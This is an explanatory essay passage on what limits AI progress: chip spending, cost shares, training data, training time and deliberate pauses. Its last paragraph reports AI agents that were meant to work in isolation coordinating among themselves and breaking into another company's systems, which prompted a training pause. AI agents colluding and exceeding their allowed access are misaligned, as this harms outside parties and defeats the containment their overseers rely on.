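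Companies' spending on chips and power stations is strong evidence that more hardware is valuable, since they would not spend the money if they expected to gain nothing from it. Hardware therefore probably limits the current pace of progress.

Heavy spending on chips doesn't show that present hardware is insufficient for human-level AI, because much of the money would go to hardware even if software were the main obstacle. Companies need chips to serve paying customers, and demand for that service would grow even if research needed no more computing. A company that fears its rivals may also buy chips to reach human-level AI a year earlier, even if it could eventually get there with the chips it has. And companies can buy chips far more reliably than they can buy new ideas. A developer can estimate how much ten times the computing will improve a known method, but can't buy a method that nobody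 has discovered.

Automating research makes the evidence even harder to interpret. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips are now used for some of the research work as well as for experiments, so a company short of good researchers has a new reason to buy hardware.

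How companies divide their spending is better evidence of what limits progress than how much they spend. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage increase in output from 1% more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If the same share applies to research as a whole, 1% more labour adds about a third of a percent to research effort, and 1% more of everything else adds about two thirds of a percent. Both labour and hardware would then limit progress, and hardware would probably limit it more.

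These shares describe the effects of small changes from current levels. They can't show what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold while hardware stayed fixed, because the effect of extra labour might collapse or hold steady, depending on ρ. They also reflect what companies believe will work, and most have planned around larger models.

### Data, time and pauses

A lack of training data can limit the creation of a human-level system, as can a lack of chips or of ideas for algorithms. Chan and colleagues say the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers already get around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. In biology, checking an attempt may mean waiting for laboratory results, and in many jobs no automatic check exists.

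If better data explains much of the progress credited to algorithms, as Epoch AI thinks, AI programmers could not continue that progress just by inventing better networks. They might still help by building simulated tasks for other models to train on.

Training time is another limit. The longest training runs take three months or more, so a developer who waited for each model to finish before designing the next could complete at most four in a year. With a method ten times as efficient, the developer could train an equally good model in nine days or a better one in 90, but not both at once. Updating an existing model avoids part of the wait, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go. In its report on automating AI research, Forethought lists retraining time and fixed computing power as the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, but judges that both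 have plausible workarounds.

People can also decide to stop building data centres or training AI. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In July, around 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Chan and colleagues. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. During a pause like that, neither faster chips nor better algorithms would bring human-level AI sooner, because the developer is waiting for a way to control the AI it has already built.
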